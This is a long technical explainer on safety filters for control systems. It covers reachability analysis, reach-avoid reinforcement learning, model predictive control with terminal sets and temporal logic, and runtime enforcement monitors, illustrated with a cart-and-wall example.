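| Constrained terminal set | Be in the terminal set at T and obey the constraints until then | the smaller of ℓ at T and the lowest c |
| Reach-avoid | Enter the target by T and obey the constraints until then | for each time, the smaller of r and the lowest c so far; then the highest of these |
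| Generalized reach-avoid | Complete the reach-avoid task or the constrained terminal-set task | the larger of the two scores |

The designer can recover an earlier task by removing the parts that task doesn't need. Setting r to minus infinity removes the target, and setting c to plus infinity removes the constraints. For the avoid task, the designer removes the target and makes the terminal set large enough to include every state that satisfies the constraints at T.

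Computing the values of two tasks joined by "or" separately and taking the larger can underestimate the value of the combined task. In a simple example from Hirsch and colleagues, a point on a line starts at −2, and its velocity is the sum of an action between 0 and 1 and a disturbance between −1 and 1. Within four seconds, it must either enter the target between −1 and 1 or finish anywhere below 1. The opponent can keep it out of the target by pushing left, or make it finish above 1 by pushing right. But to finish above 1, the point has to pass through the target. The opponent can therefore block either task alone but not both, so the controller always succeeds.

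In one of their simulations, a drone over water faces gusts too strong for it to resist. For ten seconds, it must stay within 9 m of an antenna, unless it reaches a landing pad first. From some positions, it can guarantee neither reaching the pad nor staying in range, but it can guarantee that it will do one or the other.

The terminal set is also useful when a system changes abruptly. In another simulation, a patient receives two drugs in three two-hour infusions, with two-hour breaks. The treatment has to reach a target effect while its toxicity stays below a limit. This is an ordinary reach-avoid task, except that the dynamics change whenever an infusion starts or stops. Hirsch and colleagues solve the last interval between these changes first, use its value as the terminal margin ℓ of the interval before, and repeat this back to the start.

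### How far the standard equation extends

All of these tasks share one differential equation:

min{ c − V, max{ r − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f } } = 0

They differ in the margins r and c and in the value of V at time T. In a reach-avoid task, V at time T is min{ c, r }, so the margins determine it. In the generalized task, it is min{ c, max{ r, ℓ } }, and the designer can choose ℓ freely. Hirsch and colleagues prove that every sufficiently regular solution of the equation is the value of a generalized reach-avoid task.

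The theorem requires the margins r and c to be continuous functions of state and time, where r may be minus infinity but not plus infinity, and c may be plus infinity but not minus infinity. The sets of actions and disturbances must be closed and bounded. The dynamics f must be continuous up to and including time T, grow at most linearly with the size of the state, and be Lipschitz continuous in the state on every bounded region. V must be a viscosity solution on a time interval that runs up to but excludes T, and must be uniformly continuous over every closed, bounded region of states from any moment in that interval up to T. Under these conditions, V is the value of the generalized task with the same r and c, and ℓ is the limit of V as time approaches T.

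The proof uses the fact that any solution must lie between min{ c, r } and c. Because V is uniformly continuous, it extends to time T. If ℓ equals V at that time, the generalized task's value function has the same final values as V. Only one solution can have those values, so the two functions are equal. Without uniform continuity, the result can fail. For a point moving at speed up to 1, with no target or constraints, the function −1/(|x| + 1 − t) solves the equation between t = 0 and t = 1. At x = 0 it falls to minus infinity as t approaches 1, so no real-valued ℓ can match it.

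The 2023 claim that such methods handle only reach-avoid specifications is therefore almost exactly right for a single solution of the standard equation. The terminal set goes slightly beyond the reach-avoid class, but the same paper shows that it is the limit of ordinary targets that appear only in the last fraction of a second.

The theorem still allows richer requirements, because it is about values, and different requirements can have the same value. Since ℓ can be any continuous function, it can be the value of another task that begins at T, so researchers can chain tasks together. The theorem also assumes a given list of state variables, which a designer can extend. A value function of position, speed and time can't express the rule that limits the cart to 1 m/s once it has been past p = 8. If the designer adds a variable that records whether the cart has been past 8, the rule becomes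 an avoid requirement, and the same equation applies. The theorem covers only finite horizons, so it doesn't settle what the method can do for requirements that never end, such as visiting the charger again and again.

### Why the cost grows with dimension

The usual way to solve the equation is to store V on a grid of states and update every point at each time step. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points. A system with six variables needs a trillion, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each, and a quadrotor with 13 variables needs 10²⁶. Each extra variable multiplies both the memory and the computing time by 100, so even a hundredfold improvement in hardware allows only one more variable.

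Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, treat systems with more than six variables as intractable. For some large systems, but not all, designers can split the system into independent parts or restrict the safe set to a simple shape.

### Learning the value from experience

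A reinforcement-learning agent can estimate V from the states it visits, without a grid. Its updates should converge to V from any starting guess. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieves this with a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Each update then shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least a fixed proportion, a property called contraction.

The avoid recursion is not a contraction. For example, an agent might start by assigning every state a value of −100. In a safe state, the clearance is zero or more and the best next value is −100. The update takes the smaller of the two, so it returns −100 every time, and the agent never learns that the state is safe.

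As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount factor in 2019 to solve this problem. In the cart's notation, with β between 0 and 1, the update is

V(x) = (1 − β) c(x) + β min{ c(x), max_u V(next state) }

According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), β can be read as the probability that the episode continues after the current step. The update has a single solution, which approaches the true V as β approaches 1.

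With a smaller β, an unsafe state can look safe. At p = 7 and v = 4, where the crash is two seconds away, the true value is −1. With one-second steps, the discounted value is about −0.5 for β = 0.9 but about +0.4 for β = 0.7. The discounted value is higher because it includes the chance that the episode ends before the crash.

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues extended the idea to reach-avoid problems and removed this danger. In the cart's notation, their update is

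V(x) = (1 − β) min{ c, r } + β min{ c, max{ r, max_u V(next state) } }

If the episode ends early, the score is now positive only if the cart is already in the target, so ending early can't turn a failure into a success. They proved that for every β below 1, the set of states with a successful score lies inside the true reach-avoid set. This inner set grows with β and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as β approaches 1. They also proved that a learning algorithm that stores its values in a table converges to the solution.

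These proofs don't extend to neural networks, and the networks made substantial errors in the experiments. For a simple car with three state variables, the rate of false successes, where the network predicted success but the learned controller failed, was between 6.6% and 7.9%. The rate was 20% for a simulated lunar lander with six variables, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tries to reach a target and another tries to catch the first.

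Hsu and colleagues therefore check each action by simulation instead of relying on the network's predictions. Before each action, they simulate what would happen if the learned controller took over afterwards, and they allow the action only if the simulation succeeds. For the simple car, this reduced false successes to zero, but only because the simulator was accurate.

In the car-chasing game, the network also has to learn the moves of the attacker's opponent, the defender. Hsu and colleagues took starting states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender and tried tens of thousands of other action sequences for the defender. In 33% of these states, they found one that stopped the attacker. The learned defender was therefore often weaker than the worst-case opponent, so beating it doesn't prove that the attacker's controller can handle every disturbance.

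More recent methods try to keep the contraction without distorting V. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) presents a discounted update that preserves the boundary of the reachable set. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use no discount and compute V one moment at a time, working backward from the end. At each moment, they average the state's already computed value at the next moment with the best value among nearby states at the current moment, which is still unknown. The current clearance then caps the average. The update is a contraction because the unknown value has a weight below one. They prove that the exact version approaches the true V as the steps shrink.

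### Neural networks for larger systems

A method called DeepReach, from 2021, trains a neural network to satisfy the differential equation at randomly chosen states and times. This avoids the grid, but training can go badly wrong. Feng and colleagues improved it in 2025 by also giving the network approximate values that they computed by simulating many possible action sequences. They then tested the learned safe set and shrank it until they could be almost certain that at most 0.1% of its states were unsafe. The table shows how much of the space this verified set covered:

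| System | State variables | DeepReach alone | With simulated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

The first two rows give shares of the whole region of states under study. The quadrotor's failure set takes up 3.1% of that region, so 96.9% is the most any method could achieve. The last row gives the share of the true reachable set, which is known because the system splits into small parts. One variable influences 39 others, and those don't influence each other, so the system is a better test of size than of complexity. The racing car was harder to learn, although it has only seven variables. These results also assume no disturbance.

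The gradient-free method of Feng and colleagues includes a disturbance, and it finds the best move for both the controller and the disturbance by comparing the values that follow from extreme actions. On an 80-variable version of the publisher-subscriber system, it wrongly predicted success for 2.1% of the states from which success was impossible, and it missed almost none of the states from which success was possible. In a reach-avoid test, two cars had to pass each other at a bottleneck, and one had to give way early. The learned controller succeeded in 99.7% of 100,000 runs, compared with fewer than 4% for the two other methods tested.

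They also trained a filter for a racing car that receives an overhead image of the track with more than 16,000 pixels. In 50 simulated trials on unfamiliar tracks, the filtered car never crashed, while the same controller without the filter crashed in 48% of trials. On a real model car, the filter completed ten laps without a collision, while the unfiltered car had three collisions in its first lap. These results are good, but they don't prove that the filter works in every state.

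Overall error rates can also hide serious mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared several methods on the 40-variable system, using each method's best training setting. The 2025 method had the best overall scores, and only 0.25% of the states it labelled safe were unsafe. But its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72 of 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. Contract2Reach got the number wrong in 27 slices, though 3% of the states it labelled safe were unsafe. Errors at the boundary matter most because that is where a filter has to decide whether to intervene. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to overestimate the unsafe set, so that mistakes are more likely to make the filter too cautious than to let the system fail.

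### Computing sets of states directly

Set-based reachability starts with a set of possible initial states and computes all the states that the system may enter under a given controller, rather than calculating a value for every state. *Reachability Analysis Using Constrained Polynomial Logical Zonotopes* (Hafez, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes verifying safety by checking whether this computed set overlaps the unsafe set.

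Suppose sensors place the cart between p = 5 and p = 5.2, with a speed between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, and it brakes fully for one second. It must then be between p = 5.9 and p = 6.3, with a speed of at most 0.1 m/s in either direction. For complicated systems, the exact set of reachable states may have an awkward shape, so the method encloses it in a simpler one. A common choice is a zonotope, which contains every point that can be reached by starting at a centre and adding a limited multiple of each vector in a list. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) uses zonotopes to enclose the reachable sets of nonlinear systems.

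If the enclosing set doesn't touch the failure set, the system is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the system can't reach. To prove that the system reaches a target, the engineer has to show that the whole enclosing set lies inside the target at some moment.

According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), the computation time of many set-based methods grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, while that of Hamilton-Jacobi methods grows exponentially. Engineers can also use set-based methods to compute invariant sets for safety filters, but a loose enclosure can make a filter reject safe actions.

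## How model predictive control looks ahead to stay safe

Reachability analysis computes in advance whether each state is safe, which becomes impractical for large systems. Model predictive control instead plans a short way ahead at every step, starting only from the current state. A safety filter built on this idea allows the agent's action if a plan starting with that action can end somewhere safe. Planning while the system runs requires a fast computer, but this approach can handle many more state variables than grid-based reachability analysis.

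### The planning loop

In its ordinary form, model predictive control is a complete controller. It measures the current state and uses a model to predict the states x₁, …, x_N that would follow from a sequence of N actions, where N is the horizon. An optimiser looks for the sequence with the lowest cost, such as energy use or distance from a desired path, among those that keep every predicted state and action within its limits. The controller applies only the first action, then measures the state again and makes a new plan, so errors in the model have less chance to build up.

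The limits are hard constraints, but they apply only within the horizon. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Reach-avoid Analysis*, call the method "greedy" because it may steer the system into a state from which it cannot avoid a later violation.

Suppose the cart's controller works in steps of half a second and plans two steps ahead. At p = 7 and v = 4, the cart is certain to hit the wall. Under full braking it is at p = 8.75 after one step and at p = 10 after two, still moving at 2 m/s. Neither position is past the wall, so the controller accepts the plan. Half a second later it plans again from p = 8.75 and v = 3. Full braking now leads to p = 10 and then p = 10.75, so the optimiser finds no plan that meets the constraints. With a three-step horizon, the controller would have detected this crash, but a faster cart needs a longer horizon.

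### A safe ending for every plan

The usual remedy is a terminal set, a control invariant set outside the failure set in which every plan must end. The predictive safety filter, as Wabersich and colleagues present it, solves this problem at each step:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_agent‖ over the actions u₀, …, u_{N−1}, subject to

- x₀ is the current state, and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)
- x_i is outside the failure set and u_i is within its limits, for i = 0, …, N−1
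- x_N is in the terminal set

The objective includes only the first action. The rest of the plan is an escape route, which the system rarely follows to the end because the filter computes a new plan half a second later. The agent can move freely as long as a way back to the terminal set exists.

A terminal set keeps a filter with a short horizon from accepting unsafe states, but it can also make the filter reject safe ones. For the cart, a simple terminal set consists of the states in which it stands still at or before the wall. From p = 7 and v = 4, no plan of any length ends in this set, so the filter correctly rejects the state. From p = 6 and v = 4, the cart can stop exactly at the wall, 4 m away. Full braking reduces its speed by 1 m/s per step, so stopping takes four steps. With a horizon of only three steps, the cart would be at p = 9.75 and still moving at 1 m/s when the plan ends,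 and the filter would wrongly reject a safe state.

The three-step filter is also too restrictive far from the wall. A cart that starts from rest could never exceed 2 m/s, even with 100 m of free track, because only two steps remain for stopping after the first action. A larger terminal set solves this. If it contains every state whose stopping distance fits into the remaining space, the filter can accept every safe state with a horizon of one step. But that set is what the designer set out to find, and for most systems nobody knows it exactly.

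### Why the filter never runs out of plans

If the filter finds a plan at the start, it can find one at every later step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility, and the proof is short:

1. At some step, the filter has a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} that leads through allowed states x₁, …, x_{N−1} to a state x_N in the terminal set.
2. The system carries out u₀ and arrives at x₁, as the model predicted.
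3. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} still lead from x₁ to x_N through allowed states. They form a plan that is one action too short.
4. Because the terminal set is control invariant, some action takes the system from x_N to another state in the set. Adding this action to the end completes the new plan.

The same argument applies at every later step. Every state the system visits is the first state of a valid plan, so the system never enters the failure set. The states from which the filter can find a plan therefore also form a control invariant set. The filter enlarges a small safe set that the designer knows, without requiring an explicit formula for the larger set.

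The proof also gives the optimiser a good starting point, which is the old plan with one action added. Dokania and Nakka (2026) report in *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* that starting this way made their simulations much faster.

The method assumes that the system arrives exactly at x₁, but a gust may push it to a state from which no plan exists. Robust versions account for this by tightening the constraints along the horizon. A wind that accelerates the cart by up to 0.5 m/s² can move it by about 6 cm in the first step and by 1 m over four steps, so a four-step plan would need an extra metre of clearance at its end. Another option is to allow small constraint violations at a high penalty. The optimiser then always returns an action, but, as Wabersich and colleagues note, the system may never get back to the safe set.

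### What a longer horizon gains

Dokania and Nakka measured how much the safe set grows with the horizon. They simulated a vehicle that can accelerate, brake and turn near a round obstacle 1 m in radius. Their barrier function was the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, much like the cart's. It ignores the direction of travel, so it treats a vehicle driving past the obstacle like one driving straight at it. They compared a planner that enforced the barrier at every step with one that enforced it only at the end of the plan and otherwise just kept the vehicle out of the obstacle. The table shows the share of 10,000 starting positions from which each planner found a plan, with steps of 0.05 seconds:

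| Where the planner enforces the barrier | Horizon | 1 m/s, not turning | 1.5 m/s, turning fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 2 to 21 steps | 72% | 44% |
| At the end only | 2 steps | 74% | 48% |
| At the end only | 6 steps | 80% | 61% |
| At the end only | 21 steps | 84% | 80% |

Looking further ahead doesn't help when every predicted state has to satisfy the barrier, because a vehicle in the barrier's safe set can always stay there. When only the last predicted state has to satisfy it, the vehicle could also circle 10 cm from the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s, where the barrier function is always negative. The theorem behind these results shows that the vehicle stays in the largest control invariant set outside the obstacle. This is the same avoid guarantee that reachability analysis gives.

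Wabersich and colleagues compared safety filters on a pendulum. A predictive filter with a horizon of 20 steps, or one second, had a safe set about as large as the one from reachability analysis and changed the torque smoothly, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the other filters. With a two-step horizon, it was among the most intrusive filters in the test.

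### Filters with a fixed backup policy

Designers can avoid most of this computation by fixing the escape manoeuvre in advance. The filter then only has to simulate the manoeuvre and check that it reaches the terminal set without a failure on the way. Kim and colleagues compare three such filters, which differ in how they use the simulation.

A backup barrier function uses the escape the way the cart's barrier uses full braking, and corrects the agent's action with a quadratic program. Model predictive shielding instead checks whether the escape would still work if the agent acted for one more control interval. If so, the agent acts. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. A third filter, gatekeeper, tries many times for switching to the backup policy, up to a limit, and lets the agent continue if the escape works after any of them. Model predictive shielding is the special case in which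 gatekeeper tries only the shortest switching time, so gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts.

The difference matters when turning back is impossible for a while but going on is safe. In one simulation, a robot has to travel down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot can shelter in a side pocket or at the goal. On the way it must cross a stretch from which it can no longer get back to the pocket in time. Filters that consider only an immediate return won't let it cross. The results are averages over five runs:

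| Filter | Steps on which the agent kept control | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes |

In a highway simulation, the figures were 60.8%, 67.5% and 100%, and all three filters reached the goal. Each scenario had only five runs, but the ordering of shielding and gatekeeper agrees with the theorem. Gatekeeper can still be too cautious if the backup policy is poor or the longest switching time is too short. Its proof doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches the goal either, because the goal is included only as another place where the robot can wait safely.

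### Planning to reach a target

A planner can also be guaranteed to reach its target if the end of the plan has to make progress toward it. Ren and colleagues consider a spacecraft that must dock at a specific position and speed. Since it arrives moving, it can't stay in the target set, so the target is not control invariant and can't serve as an ordinary terminal set. They instead use a reach-avoid set, which contains states from which a known controller reaches the target safely.

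The set comes from a discrete version of Xue's guidance-barrier function. Under the known controller, h grows by at least a factor λ > 1 at every step outside the target. The planner requires h at the last state of each new plan to be at least λ times its value at the last state of the previous plan. Because h can't exceed a bound M in the target, the system must reach it within log_λ( M / h(x₀) ) steps. With λ = 1.1, M = 1 and a starting value of 0.1, the limit is 24 steps. The guarantee is exactly *safe* U *goal*, meaning that the system stays safe until it reaches the goal.

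The method needs one successful trajectory to start, such as a very slow lap for a racing car. It then improves on this trajectory in rounds. Ren and colleagues prove that the cost never rises from one round to the next, assuming each round yields a reach-avoid set containing the latest trajectory. When the equations of motion aren't polynomials, they compute the set from samples, and the proof is no longer rigorous.

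In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) make the safety filter also steer the system to a chosen resting point. The filter scores each plan by the system's distance from that point and accepts only plans that score below a limit. The limit falls from step to step until the system is at rest. The agent can still choose among many routes, but the system converges to the resting point whatever the agent proposes.

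Convergence means that the system eventually comes within, say, a centimetre of the point and stays there forever. In temporal logic this is F G *near*, an "always" inside an "eventually", so taken literally it lies outside the reach-avoid class. Stabilising a system at a point is also the traditional purpose of model predictive control, so the 2023 claim describes the method too narrowly. The step beyond reach-avoid is small, however, because "reach and stay" amounts to reaching a control invariant set inside the target.

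### Temporal logic inside the plan

Within the horizon, a planner can impose much richer rules because it can constrain any combination of states in the predicted trajectory. In *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017) automatically translate formulas in this logic into constraints, using binary (0 or 1) variables.

Take the rule that the cart must never again exceed 1 m/s once it has been past p = 8. For each step i, a binary variable z_i records whether the cart is past 8:

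p_i − 8 ≤ M z_i − ε

8 − p_i ≤ M (1 − z_i) − ε

Here M is a number larger than any distance on the track, and ε is tiny. If z_i is 0, the first line forces the cart to be short of 8. If z_i is 1, the second line forces it to be past 8. A further variable b_i is 1 if any z up to step i is 1, which takes a few more linear inequalities. The speed limit is then

|v_i| ≤ 1 + M (1 − b_i)

When b_i is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the limit has no effect. When b_i is 1, the limit is 1 m/s.

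Other operators work similarly. "Eventually" is an "or" over the steps of the plan, and "always" is an "and". "*Safe* until *goal*" holds at a step if *goal* holds there, or if *safe* holds there and "*safe* until *goal*" holds at the next step. A last constraint requires the variable for the complete formula to be 1 at the start of the plan.

Raman and colleagues prove that formulas built only from linear conditions, "and" and "always", such as "always stay left of the wall", need no binary variables. If the rest of the problem is a linear program, adding such a formula keeps it a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Reaching a charger requires choosing when to be there, and avoiding a box in the middle of a room requires choosing which side to pass. Each choice needs binary variables, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

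The horizon must also be long enough to determine whether the formula is true. Suppose that at every moment of the next 10 seconds, the cart must be no more than 5 seconds away from its next visit to the charger. The plan must then cover 15 seconds, or 30 steps. With one variable per step for each end of the charger, the problem has about 60 binary variables and up to 10¹⁸ combinations, though solvers can usually rule out most of them early. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) concluded that real-time use was restricted to small systems.

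Better encodings have eased this. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (2022) reduces the number of binary variables. In *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*, Kurtz and Lin (2021) made the problem larger but let the solver discard bad combinations sooner, which cut computing times by up to several orders of magnitude for a simulated robot on a grid. In *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) split a long formula into pieces that cover separate stretches of time and linked them with terminal constraints.

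### Before and after the plan

A rule may depend on what happened before the plan begins. For example, if the cart went past 8 a minute ago, b must be 1 from the first step. Raman and colleagues therefore keep a record of recent states and include it in the optimisation as fixed values.

A trajectory's past can also distort its robustness score. If the cart once came within half a metre of the wall, the avoid score of its whole trajectory can never exceed 0.5, so maximising this score does not favour a later clearance of 5 m over one of 1 m. In *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025) score only the future part of the trajectory. After each step, they rewrite the formula it is scored against to contain only what is still left to satisfy. In simulation, this worked better than the traditional score.

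Ensuring safety after the plan ends is harder. For a rule of the form "always φ", where φ has a time limit, Raman and colleagues plan over twice that limit and move the window forward. They prove that the resulting infinite trajectory satisfies the rule, provided the optimiser finds a plan at every step. Their method has no terminal set to ensure that it does, and the proof also assumes an exact forecast of the disturbance.

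For the cart's speed rule, a terminal set closes this gap. A cart at rest obeys the rule whether or not it has been past 8, so a plan that ends at a standstill can always be extended by staying still, and the proof of recursive feasibility still applies. Model predictive control can therefore enforce the rule forever, as long as the controller remembers whether the cart has been past 8. When the state includes that memory, the proof again shows that the system stays in a control invariant set. The 2023 claim is wrong about the rules a planner can follow within its horizon, but close to right about what the standard proofs guarantee beyond it.

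A plan can also end by returning to one of its earlier states, after which the system repeats the loop forever. Raman and colleagues encode this with one more binary variable per step, which selects the state to return to. A cart that leaves the charger and comes back with the same position and speed can then satisfy G F *goal*, the requirement to visit the charger infinitely often. The states on the loop form a control invariant set, but the cart satisfies the formula by passing through them in order. The method misses solutions that never repeat a state exactly, and the proof holds only while nothing pushes the cart off the loop.

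Researchers can also handle the logic in a separate layer above the planner. Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues (2026) do this in *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* for a robot in two rooms joined by a sliding door. The robot must go to whichever of three places a user keeps requesting, and its own movements open and close the door. The upper layer turns the temporal logic formula into a finite list of tasks. Each task specifies where to go and stay, and what to avoid, while a given request and door position last. The planner carries out one task at a time, with constraints tightened against disturbances, and a local controller holds the robot in place once it arrives. The full formula is far richer than reach-avoid, but the planner receives only reach-avoid-stay tasks. The proof that the planner will keep finding plans covers only motion without disturbances,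 so when there are disturbances, the guarantee that the robot avoids the walls depends on the optimiser still finding a solution.

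## What a filter that checks one action at a time can guarantee

Barrier functions, reachability analysis and model predictive control can each supply the test inside a safety filter, which checks whether the system could still meet its specification after the proposed action. With a barrier function, the action passes if h can stay at zero or above; with reachability analysis, if the value is not negative; and with model predictive control, if the planner finds a plan. Passing this test at every step is enough to meet an avoid requirement, because a system that can always still avoid failure never fails, but it is not enough to meet a reach requirement, because a system can remain able to reach its target forever without going there.

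Computer security researchers ran into a similar limit in the programs they use to monitor other programs.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next one would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system file access controls work this way. The monitor's decision can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or might have done instead.

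Schneider concluded that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Since it observes a single run, whether a run meets the rule must depend on that run alone. The program may also stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation now and rely on later steps to repair it. And if the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. A rule that fits these conditions is a safety property.

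One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file. The cart's speed limit after it has been past p = 8 has the same form, so a rule can depend on the past and still be enforceable. Another example requires an online shop to deliver the service a customer has paid for. After a payment, the monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver if the seller does nothing.

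The monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. A rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but halting the program doesn't enforce it, because the seconds keep passing. If the limit is in program steps instead, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps. Machines are like the harder case, the limit in seconds, because a cart moving at 4 m/s keeps moving after its control program halts.

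Halting also makes it easy to combine rules. If two monitors each enforce one rule and either can halt the program, the program obeys both rules. The cart's two barriers, one for the wall and one for a minimum speed, conflicted because a cart that must keep moving has no equivalent of halting.

Unlike Schneider's monitors, a safety filter has a model that predicts what an action will lead to. Schneider left open how much power such information about the future adds.

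### Monitors that can insert and suppress actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) call a monitor that can only halt a program a truncation automaton. Their edit automaton can also suppress an action that the program attempts, or insert one that it didn't attempt. They require any monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeys the rule.

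An edit automaton can hold back a program's actions while signalling to the program that they have gone through, then release them once the held-back sequence obeys the rule. For example, a rule might require that a program that does anything must eventually record an audit. This is a liveness property because a run without an audit can always add one later. The automaton holds back every action until the audit appears.

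Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal property". Under such a property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. "Reasonable" means that a computer can decide whether a finite run is acceptable, and that doing nothing is acceptable. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, but not the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program can close every file but always open another one first, so the files are never all closed at once and the monitor can never release the actions it is holding.

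The gain is limited because the audit still depends on the program. The monitor replaces "an audit must eventually happen" with "nothing takes effect until an audit has happened". If the program never records an audit, the monitor releases nothing, and this still counts as success under the theorem.

A safety filter can't use the trick anyway. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, and that it can't hold back an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Motor commands have both problems, because the agent's next observation depends on what the motor did, and the cart keeps moving while the filter waits. The filter has to choose some action at every control cycle, so it can only replace one action with another.

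Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, built monitors of this kind for the small computers that run pumps and valves in industrial plants. A separate device sits between the controller and the plant. It blocks wrong commands and issues correct ones if malware has stopped the controller from doing so. They tested the device against five kinds of malware on a simulated water-treatment plant.

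Lanotte and colleagues express rules as patterns that a finite automaton can recognise, with the condition that every loop in the automaton passes through an accepting state. According to them, this is the largest class of such patterns that an edit automaton with finite memory can enforce. The condition works like a deadline for reaching an accepting state. An automaton with 20 states must revisit a state within 20 steps, which completes a loop, so it must have passed through an accepting state by then.

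### A target that stays one step away

So and colleagues illustrate the problem for control methods with a system that has two states, 0 and 1. The action is the choice of the next state, and the specification is to reach state 1 eventually. Whatever the system does now, it can go to state 1 on the following step, so the best achievable score is the same after every action. An agent that always chooses 0 never reaches state 1, yet a filter that checks only whether success is still possible approves all of its actions.

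The cart can do the same thing. At rest at p = 5, it has a reach-avoid value of 0.5, because it could drive to the middle of the charger without going near the wall. If the agent always proposes zero acceleration, the value stays at 0.5. A planner doesn't help if it accepts any action after which the cart can reach the charger within, say, three seconds. The cart needs only two seconds from rest at p = 5, and the three-second limit restarts with every new plan, so the planner keeps accepting zero acceleration.

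The example is also a problem for a controller that has no agent to filter and just takes the action with the highest value. Both actions have the same value, so it can choose 0 every time. In ordinary reinforcement learning with discounted rewards, taking the highest-valued action is optimal. To repair their controller, So and colleagues find the shortest time in which the best score is achievable and treat that as the deadline. They credit Li, Gong and Herbert (2025) with also noticing the problem in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, which gives the reach-avoid value a time discount. A discount can make a controller prefer to arrive early, but it doesn't fix the filter, because the filter checks only whether the value indicates success, and the waiting cart passes that check with or without a discount.

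The methods of Xue, of Ren and colleagues, and of Milios and colleagues prove that the system reaches its target, because they require steady progress toward it, which rules out waiting.

A better test of single actions wouldn't get around this. Suppose a filter has to guarantee that the cart reaches the charger, but must also leave alone any agent that would have got there by itself. An agent could wait an hour or a year before setting off and still get there. Up to any given moment, an agent that will never set off looks exactly like one that will set off later, so the filter can't interfere with either. A filter that guarantees arrival must therefore give up transparency and interfere with some agents that would have reached the charger by themselves.

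### What the 2026 theorems guarantee

So and colleagues build a filter for a whole temporal-logic formula. For each proposed action, a function Q gives the best score the system can still achieve, given everything that has happened so far. If Q is zero or more, the filter passes the action on. Otherwise it replaces the action with the one that has the highest Q.

They prove two theorems about the filter. The first is that if the system starts with an action available for which Q is zero or more, the filter keeps Q at zero or more at every later step, whatever the agent proposes, so the formula remains satisfiable. The second guarantees that the system actually satisfies the formula, but it also requires that every trajectory along which the value never falls below zero satisfy the formula. The two-state example violates this condition. The condition holds if the formula contains no "until",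 or if every "until" in it has a deadline, as So and colleagues show. "Eventually" counts as an "until" here.

A deadline changes what happens to the waiting cart because the time left becomes part of the state. Suppose the cart at p = 5 has to reach the charger within 10 seconds. At full acceleration it covers the 4 m to the edge of the charger in two seconds, so the filter lets it stand still for eight. If the agent then proposes to wait another tenth of a second, the filter makes the cart accelerate, because in the remaining 1.9 seconds it could cover only 3.61 m. When no time is left, success is still possible only if the cart has already arrived.

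The same reasoning applies to requirements other than deadlines. The filter ensures that the trajectory so far can always be continued in a way that meets the requirement. If a trajectory violates a safety property, some finite beginning of it can't be continued successfully, so the filter intervenes before the system gets that far. Other requirements can be violated by a trajectory whose every finite beginning could still be continued successfully, and the filter approves every action of an agent that proposes such a trajectory. The exceptions are cases where the physics rules such trajectories out, for example if the cart stood on a slope that rolled it into the charger whatever the agent did. Because the filter has a model and can replace actions, it can enforce safety properties that a halting monitor can't, such as deadlines in seconds, but it still enforces only safety properties.

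"Reach-avoid" is therefore a poor description of what filters can do. With enough memory, a filter can enforce a speed limit that applies once the cart has gone past 8, which a reach-avoid requirement on position and speed can't express. But checking that success remains possible doesn't enforce "eventually reach the charger", even though that is a simple reach requirement.

### Safe but stuck

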